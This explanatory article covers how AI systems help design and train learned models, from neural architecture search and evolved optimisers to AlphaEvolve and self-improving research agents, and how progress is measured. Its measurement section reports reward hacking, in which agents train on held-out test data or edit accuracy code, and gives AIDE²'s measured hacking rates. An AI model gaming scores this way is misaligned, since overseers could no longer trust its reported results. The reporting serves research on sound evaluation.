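# Can AI systems design and train new learned models, and how is progress measured?

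## What it means for an AI system to build a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are learned models. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all the work of collecting the data, designing the program's structure, writing the training code and judging the result. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and researchers call this the automation of AI research, or AI R&D automation.

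In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Current practice looks more ordinary. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies, the ones that make the most capable models, already use their own best models to help make the next. The report is based on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see this practice as the start of the process Good described, while others see an improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "build", which covers jobs of very different sizes, the smallest of which takes about ten lines of code.

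### A small model, step by step

A program that reads handwritten digits is one example of a learned model. To build it, somebody has to choose the task and then gather pictures, say 60,000, each labeled with the correct digit. They keep some pictures out of training to test the program, because it can score perfectly on the pictures it trained on and still fail on new ones.

The next step is to choose the architecture, which is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. A sample script in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a convolutional network with a depth of four. This type of network slides small filters across a picture. The script also sets the hyperparameters, which are settings that don't change during training. One is the learning rate, here 0.0003, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

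Then training starts. The network turns each picture into ten probabilities, one per digit, and the script computes a loss from the probability p that the network gave to the right digit:

L = −log p

An untrained network spreads its probabilities roughly evenly, so p is about 0.1 and the loss about 2.3. At p = 0.9 the loss is only about 0.1. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight w has to move for the loss to fall, and in the simplest version of the method the script moves it a little way in that direction:

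w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate. After thousands of such steps the script tests the network on the pictures held back. If the accuracy disappoints, somebody tries a deeper network, a smaller learning rate or cleaner pictures, and trains again.

Computers have always fitted the weights of learned models. AI systems might also take over the choices around that fitting. Making these choices takes a lot of compute (processor time), because often the only way to check one is to train a network with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI laboratories often give a large part of their compute to experiments.

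A large language model is trained with the same loop, but at a much larger scale and in two stages. In pre-training, the data are text and the right answer is the next word or word fragment, so nobody has to label anything. This produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a specialist. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though more compute for pre-training still helps.

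Each stage involves work that the digit reader didn't need. Reinforcement learning requires practice tasks with automatic scoring, and one company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have written himself. Long training runs fail in odd ways, so somebody has to watch them and step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work into six phases drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. The ten-line script covers parts of three or four of these, but not deciding what is worth building.

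### Ways of handing over the choices

The oldest way to automate model building is to let an algorithm search a set of designs that people have defined. For the digit reader, a person specifies the options, such as depths from two to twenty layers and learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. The algorithm trains networks with some of these settings, compares their scores and uses the results to choose which settings to try next. When the options describe network structures, this is called neural architecture search. The algorithm can find a combination that no person would have tried, but it can only combine the options it was given.

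A language model can build a learned model because it can write code. The language model proposes a new version of the training script, a fixed program runs and scores it, and the language model uses the best versions to write its next proposal. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for algorithms this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), counts them among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. People still write the scoring program, and its quality limits how good the results can be.

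An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes and runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it stops. The software that lets it do this, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), supplies the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rule. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when somebody calls it only once. Given a folder of digit pictures and one sentence of instruction, an agent could choose the architecture, write the script, fix it if it crashed and judge when the accuracy was good enough.

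In practice, the types overlap. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI built AIDE², which has an inner agent that improves code for tasks such as training a model, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's scaffold. A fixed rule keeps a rewrite only if it raises the grade. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the rule kept seven. The weights of the underlying language models did not change.

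How much people do is separate from which technique is used. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops where a person reviews each change, loops where an automatic signal drives the changes and people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed uses an automatic signal and human audits.

### Three claims inside "AI can build AI"

The weakest claim is that an AI system can train some model. An agent that writes and runs the digit script has done this, but public code contains many such scripts, so its success is little evidence of research ability.

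A much stronger claim is that an AI system can improve a model of today's quality. To do this, it has to find better data, a faster training method or a better post-training recipe that still helps at full scale, where gains found on small models often disappear. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes agents working on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on the chosen measure, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

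The strongest claim is that an AI system can build its own successor. To do this, it would have to handle the entire pipeline, from deciding what to attempt through pre-training and post-training to judging the result, and produce a model more capable than itself. Anthropic says current systems cannot yet do this ("We are not there yet") because they fall short in their judgement about goals, though it rates Claude, its own model, as already equal or superior to skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. OpenAI's two milestones also distinguish executing research from choosing its goals. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) says would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

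Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that improving one component of a system may not improve the system's general ability to do research, and that a rising AI share of the work does not by itself show that the process is self-sustaining.

### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement broadly means AI systems building more capable successors, which in turn build the next. People agree on very little beyond that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had in mind an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, and Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, wants to reserve the term for that. By his standard, a company full of automated researchers who train a new model is not an example of recursive self-improvement.

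Most people no longer use the phrase in Yudkowsky's sense, and their definitions vary. A staff note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the different uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous improvement.

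"Recursive self-improvement" can mean loosely that AI speeds up AI research, or strictly that an AI system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. In the loose sense, it is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, observes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise considers weak, non-autonomous loops to be arguably at work already. In the strict sense, it has not happened. Reports about a single company can switch between the two meanings within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI speeding up AI research, which Anthropic said it was seeing early signs of. In June, Anthropic's own essay used it only for the fully autonomous kind. Jack Clark, an Anthropic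 co-founder who co-wrote that essay, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase because it conflates who does the work with whether progress speeds up, and they define the two separately. R&D is *automatable* when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost, whether or not anyone replaces the humans. A *self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Progress could slow down even under complete automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, and it could speed up for a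 while with people firmly in charge.

Whether AIDE² counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Its makers call it that because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. It falls well short of Anthropic's definition because it produced no new language model. Chen and colleagues would class improvement against a fixed outside evaluator as "bounded self-refinement", and AIDE²'s selection rule and grading tasks were fixed from the start.

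### What a measurement needs

Testing any of these claims requires a task, a scoring rule set in advance, and a baseline, and each of these can be flawed. At every model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The score is the speedup over the starting code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times, and without this human baseline readers couldn't judge whether 52 is a large speedup. However, Anthropic is testing its own products, and the test covers one narrow kind of research work that is unusually easy to check.

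A fixed budget matters as much as a baseline, because an agent with ten times the money can try ten times as many ideas. Srikanth and colleagues gave every version of their agent the same dollar budget per task, covering language model use and the cost of running code, so a higher grade had to come from a better way of working. They also ran each task several times and averaged the results, since a single run can do well by luck.

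The scoring rule needs protection from the system under test. Reward hacking means raising the measured score by means that do not achieve what the score was meant to measure. An agent building the digit reader could train it on the pictures meant for the final test, or edit the line that computes accuracy. The remedy in AIDE² was to keep two scores. The inner agent saw a public score while it worked, and the outer loop graded it on private data:

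g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where r₁ to r_T are the private scores on the T tasks. The grade of the best agent so far rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. A best-so-far score can only go up, however, and picking the highest of a hundred noisy grades flatters the winner. The more telling check is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Hacking did not go away. On a separate family of tasks, writing fast low-level code for processors, the rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, against 39% for the engineers' agent.

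A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect recall. Avoiding contamination is difficult in realistic tests. Toner and colleagues explain that the most realistic tests of AI research would copy real research environments, but those are either company property, which outsiders cannot use, or public, so a model may have trained on them.

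Even a clean score has limited meaning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, with much less on generating and ranking ideas. They also note that nobody knows how directly the scores translate into faster work inside a company. They propose also tracking other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how often companies let AI make high-stakes decisions.

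Forecasters still watch this capability because it could affect how quickly every other one advances. If AI systems improve AI research, past trends may understate future progress, which is METR's stated reason for studying the subject. Faster progress would also leave people less time to notice and correct problems. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen inside companies with few outward signs until its products began operating outside them. Benchmarks can give earlier warning than company records because a system must be able to do a job before anyone relies on it. But in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy, and they expected that evidence of progress on these tasks might not appear until shortly before full automation.

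## Search algorithms that design networks and learning rules

Neural architecture search grew into a major field after 2016, years before language models could write a working training script, and the algorithms in this section contain no language model. Researchers have since measured how much such a search adds to what people had already built into it, and found that it adds less than the early papers suggested.

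*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides any such search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs that the algorithm may consider. The search method, or search strategy, picks the next design to try. The evaluation method estimates how good that design is; the default is to train it fully and measure its accuracy. People choose all three parts before the search begins. For the digit reader, a person might allow a range of depths and filter sizes, let a program pick combinations at random, and give each network an hour of training.

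Researchers hold back a validation set, separate from the test pictures, and use its scores to guide the search. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. Its test set has 10,000 pictures, so one percentage point of error is 100 pictures.

### Tuning the settings

In hyperparameter search, the simplest case, the architecture usually stays fixed and the program looks for good training settings. A grid search over five learning rates and five values of another setting takes 25 training runs. Random search can try 25 different learning rates in the same number of runs, which helps if the learning rate matters more than the other setting. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions to choose the next settings.

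Stopping weak candidates early saves a lot of compute. ASHA, the version that Li and Talwalkar used, trains each candidate for one epoch (one pass through the training data), keeps training the best quarter until they reach four times as many epochs, and repeats. With 64 candidates, 16 would reach four epochs, four would reach 16 and one would reach 64. That takes at most 256 epochs in total, compared with 4,096 for training every candidate for 64 epochs. However, ASHA drops candidates that improve slowly at first, some of which would have performed best after full training.

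The best settings can differ from one architecture to the next. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, write the ideal as two nested searches:

H*(A) = argmax_H f(A, H)

A* = argmax_A f(A, H*(A))

where f(A, H) is the validation accuracy of architecture A trained with settings H, and argmax means the choice that makes the value largest. Nobody can afford a complete inner search for every architecture. Ying and colleagues used one group of settings throughout, which they had picked for its average accuracy across 50 random architectures. On smaller datasets where they could check this kind of shortcut, it ranked architectures much as the full search did, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

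### A network that writes network descriptions

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network at Google Brain, the controller, to generate descriptions of other networks. The controller was a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, with each item depending on the earlier ones. For each layer, it generated a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and a list of the earlier layers that feed into that layer. It sampled each item at random, with probabilities set by its weights.

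A fixed program then built the network, trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The cube of that accuracy was the reward, R. Calculus can't trace how the reward depends on the controller's weights, because random draws and a whole training run stand in between. Zoph and Le therefore used a reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE, which estimates the direction in which to move the weights θ from a batch of m networks:

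∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

J is the expected reward, aₜ is the t-th choice in a description, Rₖ is the reward of the k-th network and b is a running average of earlier rewards. If b is 0.70 and a network's reward is 0.75, the last factor is +0.05 and the update makes every choice in that description slightly more likely. If the reward is 0.60, the update makes those choices less likely. The rule doesn't identify which choices were responsible for the reward, so it needs a large number of networks.

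Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, the run took two weeks and started the field's modern revival. The best design had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%. The closest human-designed rival, a version of DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74%, though another version had reached 3.46%.

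Besides adding filters, people fixed the depths of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, changed the filter counts the controller could choose from, and ran a small grid search over the winning network's training settings. The 3.65% error rate is therefore due partly to the controller and partly to these human choices. Zoph and Le compared the controller with random search on a language task, and the controller's best designs were better.

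### Evolution that discards the oldest

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a much simpler evolutionary search. It designs two small modules, called cells, and the network is a stack of copies of them arranged in a fixed pattern. One type of cell keeps the image's size and the other shrinks it. Each cell contains five combinations, each of which takes two earlier results, applies an operation from a short list to each result (such as a 3×3 convolution or an average over neighbouring pixels), and adds the two outputs.

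The search trains 100 random designs to form a population and then repeats this cycle:

1. Draw 25 members at random and take the most accurate one as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and, in most cases, change one operation or the source of one input at random.
3. Train the copy for 25 epochs, measure its validation accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is.

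The last step, removing the oldest design, was new. The usual rule removes the worst member of the sample, but training is noisy, so a mediocre design that scored well once by luck could stay for the whole run and leave many descendants. When the oldest is removed instead, a design lasts only through its descendants, which have to train well again. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and they got the result they expected on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise.

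Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days. People then enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it for longer. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.34%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a version with 87 million weights labelled 82.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison, which was of similar size. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights raised its accuracy to 83.9%, a record at the time.

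Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same training code. Evolution improved fastest at the start, but reinforcement learning caught up by the end. Random search finished behind both, which is good evidence that selection helps.

### Search by gradient descent

Evolution and reinforcement learning get only one number, the score, from each network they train, so they need a lot of compute. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) gets more information from each step by making the choice of design differentiable, so that gradients can guide the search.

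A DARTS cell is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge needs one of eight operations, including "none" for no connection. This is an all-or-nothing choice, whereas gradient descent works by small changes. DARTS therefore puts all eight operations on every edge at once and mixes their outputs:

ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. With three operations and α values of 2, 0 and 0, the shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. Designing the cell now means finding good values for α. The search starts with every α at zero, which gives all operations equal shares, and then changes the values gradually.

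The mixed network also has ordinary weights w, and the best α depends on them. Liu and colleagues set this up as two-level (or bilevel) optimisation:

min over α of L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the losses on the training and validation data. The lower line trains the weights for a given mixture, and the upper line looks for the mixture whose trained weights do best on pictures that the training did not use. Solving the lower problem fully for every small change in α would be as slow as the older methods. DARTS approximates it with a single training step and alternates between two updates:

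1. Move α a little way against ∇_α L_val(w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α), α), where ξ is the size of the look-ahead step.
2. Move w a little way against ∇_w L_train(w, α).

The split between training and validation data matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues fitted α and w in alternation on all the data together, the resulting cell had an error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% of their random-search baseline. They attribute this to α overfitting, as a hyperparameter does when tuned on the training set.

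At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the strongest operations, discards the rest along with all the trained weights, and trains a larger network built from the resulting cell. This cell differs from the mixture of operations that the search optimised, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may hurt performance.

One search took a day on a single GPU. Four searches, plus a day to pick the best cell, gave an error of 2.76% with less than a five-hundredth of the compute that evolution had used. The drop from 3.34% to 2.76% overstates the improvement in design, because the DARTS network was trained with cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture, and AmoebaNet-A was not. When Liu and colleagues retrained AmoebaNet-A with their own setup, including cutout, its error was 3.12%. AmoebaNet-B, another design from the evolution experiments, had reached 2.55% with cutout.

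### How much the search contributed

Random search is the natural control for these search methods because it keeps the human-made search space but samples designs at random. Early papers tested it only lightly. The DARTS baseline was the best of 24 random designs, and a rival method's paper had tried just one. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and used the same search space.

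They tried two versions. The first, ASHA, tested more than 700 designs. The second used weight sharing, in which one large set of weights serves every design in the space. Each training step picks a random design and updates only the weights it uses. After training, the program can roughly score thousands of designs without training each one separately.

| Search | Compute for the search | CIFAR-10 test error |
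|---|---|---|
| Controller, Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs for two weeks | 4.47%, or 3.65% with filters added by hand |
| Evolution, Real and colleagues | 3,150 GPU-days | 3.34% |
| DARTS, Liu and colleagues | 5 GPU-days | 2.76% (with cutout) |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 GPU-days | 2.78% (with cutout) |
| Random search with weight sharing, Li and Talwalkar | 9.7 GPU-days | 2.85% (with cutout) |
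| Random search with early stopping, Li and Talwalkar | 9 GPU-days | 3.03% (with cutout) |

The gap between DARTS and random search was about half a percentage point in the original paper, but 0.07 points against the better random search, less than the variation between training runs of the same design. DARTS may still have a small edge, since five further runs of the random search gave errors between 2.86% and 3.00%. On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling test, the best random-search run did better than DARTS and a second run did worse, while a hand-designed network did better than both methods.

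Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent conference papers introducing new search methods gave enough detail for an exact rerun. They showed that rankings from short training runs can be unreliable. When they reran DARTS four times and trained the four resulting cells, the cell that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

The training recipe mattered more than the search. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared search methods with networks drawn at random from each method's own search space and found that searching improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.69 percentage points. Switching from the simplest training recipe to the most advanced improved accuracy by over 3 points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record.

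Settling such questions properly requires knowing how good every design in a space is. Ying and colleagues measured this for a small space of cells with at most seven nodes, nine edges and three operations. They trained each of the roughly 423,000 distinct designs three times at each of four training lengths, which produced about five million trained networks and took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips. They collected the results in a table where a search algorithm can look up a design's performance in milliseconds, so researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times with very little computation.

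Most designs in the table have an accuracy above 90%, so even a poor search is likely to find one that does. The best design reaches 94.32%. A cell modelled on ResNet, a standard human design, reaches 93.12%, so a search algorithm can improve on it by at most 1.2 points. That gain is hard to get by luck, since a random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of picking one of the top designs.

Ying and colleagues ran each search method 500 times on the table. Regularised evolution and two methods based on Bayesian optimisation did best, matching random search's final result about five times faster and then continuing to improve. Reinforcement learning also beat random search but approached the best designs much more slowly. These results are evidence that clever search helps, at least in a small space whose networks fall short of the best on CIFAR-10.

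The table couldn't be used to test DARTS or other weight-sharing methods, because they don't use the scores of separately trained designs. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) made such tests possible with a smaller space of 15,625 designs, scored on three image datasets, and compared ten algorithms on it.

Most of the accuracy in these experiments came from people, who supplied the recipe, worth about three points, and a search space in which even random designs do well. The search added between a tenth of a point and a little over one point, depending on the space and the baseline. That gain is still useful when errors are already near 3%, and it comes from compute rather than an expert's time. None of these algorithms could have invented the convolution, because it was already among the operations they were given.

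### Evolving the learning algorithm

Search algorithms can also design the learning procedure itself. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) searches over short programs built from basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from the right answers. The operations don't include ready-made neural networks or gradient descent.

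Nearly all programs in such a space are useless, which makes it far harder to search than a set of sensible cells. An evolutionary search still found working programs by starting with empty ones, changing them at random and keeping those that scored best on small tasks. In one experiment, on data labelled by a neural network with random weights, the search produced a neural network trained by gradient descent, a method that took people decades to develop.

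The researchers also started the search from a known algorithm to see how evolution would adapt it. When the task carried a risk of overfitting, evolution produced operations resembling dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the programs had to learn quickly, it produced a falling learning rate. People had invented both long before, so the experiment shows that evolution can rediscover parts of machine learning from very little, on tasks far smaller than those practitioners care about, but it leaves open whether the method can find anything better.

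Lion is the best-known attempt to do so. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), a Google team that included Real and Le searched for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. They didn't start from nothing. The first population contained AdamW, the standard optimiser for large models, and the researchers simplified the winning program by hand. For each weight w with gradient g, the final rule is:

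c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here m is a running average of past gradients, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients lose influence, and λ pulls every weight gently towards zero. Unusually, the update uses a sign function, which keeps the direction of c but ignores its size, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the pull towards zero. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

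The Google team reported that Lion raised the accuracy of one type of image model on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points, and cut the compute needed for pre-training on a large private image collection by up to a factor of five. The reported gains for language models were smaller or absent. Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

Independent comparisons on language models were less favourable to Lion. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, trained BERT and T5 on a fixed compute budget and found that Lion's advantage vanished once the standard method's learning rate fully decayed by the end of that budget. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, found that Lion, Adam and two other optimisers performed about equally well, and only plain gradient descent did worse.

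The most thorough of these tests is *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which tuned Lion and various other optimisers with equal care. Published claims of a 1.4-fold to twofold speedup over AdamW had often come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. When AdamW was well tuned, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights. Comparisons with random search had revealed the same problem in architecture search, where modest gains looked large because the baselines were weak.

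### Current uses

Architecture search now also helps to make existing language models cheaper to run. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes models derived from Meta's Llama 3 family. For each layer of a trained Llama model, Nvidia prepared several replacements that needed less computation. Some had no attention, the operation that relates each word to the others, and some had a narrower version of the layer's other main part. A search program chose one option per layer to meet speed and memory requirements with as little loss of quality as possible. Further training recovered much of the lost quality. The largest of these models has 253 billion weights, down from 405 billion. Here, too, people had designed the original model and the list of replacements.

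Researchers also still use the older methods. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) uses both NAS-Bench tables as test problems for general-purpose optimisers, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses the DARTS formulation as its worked example. The evolutionary loop has changed the most. AlphaEvolve uses a language model in place of random mutation.

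## Language models that write and select training code

Random changes to a program usually break it, so evolutionary search over code long depended on very short programs or sets of ready-made parts. A language model trained on published code can write changes that are much more likely to run and make sense, so the same kind of search can work on ordinary training code.

For the digit reader, the loop would go like this:

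1. A fixed program picks one or more earlier versions of the training script, usually high-scoring ones, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the task.
2. A language model proposes a change, such as an extra layer or a different schedule for the learning rate.
3. An evaluator runs the changed script and measures the trained network's accuracy on the validation pictures.
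4. The fixed program stores the new script with its score, and a selection rule decides which versions go into the next prompt.

Srikanth and colleagues write the proposal step as:

xᵢ = a(x₍<ᵢ₎, r(x₍<ᵢ₎))

where x₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the versions so far, r for their scores and a for the agent that proposes the next version. Everything the search learns is in the stored scripts and scores. The language model's own weights don't change, so the hundredth proposal can be better than the first only because the prompt contains better material.

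Unlike random mutation, a language model has been trained on many published tricks for training networks, so a successful proposal may be reproduced from that data. This possibility undermines claims that AI has discovered a new method, though it makes little difference to a company that just wants a faster script.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person starts it by writing task instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores later versions. A prompt sampler draws earlier programs from a database and includes them in a prompt. Two Gemini models write the new programs. The faster model, Flash, covers a wide range of ideas, while the stronger one, Pro, makes more considered suggestions. The evaluator runs and scores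 each program, and only correct programs with high scores enter the database.

If AlphaEvolve's database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can split them into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. It can also use a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Unusual programs with mediocre scores can then stay in the database long enough to be improved.

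In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, the company reports one direct saving in the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. This sped up the kernel, the low-level routine that does the multiplying, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The second number is so much smaller because the kernel is only one part of the work. If it took up a share s of the training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is:

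s × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 s

A 1% saving therefore means that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time. Saving 1% is worthwhile on a very expensive run, but halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of that size.

The other reported savings also concern the software and hardware that support the models. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention operation, by up to 32.5%. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had used the rule for over a year when it published that figure. In addition, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming generation of Google's TPU chips. The announcement does not quantify the savings from the circuit change or report how much the FlashAttention speedup shortened any training run.

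AlphaEvolve redesigned a training procedure that uses gradient descent to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices. In a sequence of 15 mutations, it changed the optimiser, the starting weights, the loss function and the hyperparameter search. The resulting procedure found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. This evidence is unusually solid because anybody can check a multiplication algorithm with algebra.

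A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next TPUs. Customers had also used it on learned models. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality, and the software company Schrödinger made training and using its models of atomic forces roughly four times as fast. These gains may be large partly because the original code left much room for improvement. A 1% gain at Google, whose engineers had already worked hard on the code, could be harder to achieve.

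People do more in this loop than the diagrams show. Google DeepMind says that its researchers could set up most of their experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true because a first evaluator is quick to write, but one that rewards only what you want can take many attempts. For example, an evaluator that timed the digit reader's script without checking accuracy would give the highest score to a script that skipped the training.

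Outsiders can't rerun AlphaEvolve because Google hasn't released its code, but they can build the same kind of loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison used Google's published numbers, so the two systems may not have had the same budget. Still, the results suggest that the basic method works outside Google.

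### Small scripts and new architectures

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch script, from March 2026, uses a much simpler version of the loop. An agent edits the training code of a small model, trains the model and keeps the edit if the validation score improves, so there is only one current version of the program. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as the simplest structure for such a search. The search can get stuck when every possible edit makes the score worse on its own but two together would improve it. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, so it can return to an old idea after a dead end.

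Keeping every improvement also lets in luck. Suppose an agent makes 99 edits that do nothing at all, and the scores of all 100 versions differ only because training is noisy. The second version has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

A log with four accepted edits out of 99 would therefore not be evidence of progress. Retraining the first and last versions several times, with different random starts, would show whether the difference between them is more than chance.

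Using a small model makes it practical to run hundreds of experiments, but a gain matters to a company training a frontier model only if it holds at a larger size. An edit that removes wasted computation has a reasonable chance of helping at any size, while the best learning rate often depends on the size of the network. Careful tuning of the baseline removed most of the advantage claimed for Lion and the other new optimisers. A convincing test would therefore apply all the accepted edits together to a larger model and compare it with a baseline tuned with equal care.

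Claims of AI-discovered architectures need the same treatment. ASI-Arch (2025) is a system in which language models propose new network designs, write the code for them and analyse the results. Unlike the controller of Zoph and Le, a language model can write operations that are not on a predefined list. This makes it harder to isolate how much the search contributed. A new design could beat human-made ones in a small training run because of a better idea, a more favourable training recipe, or chance, since it was selected as the best of many candidates.

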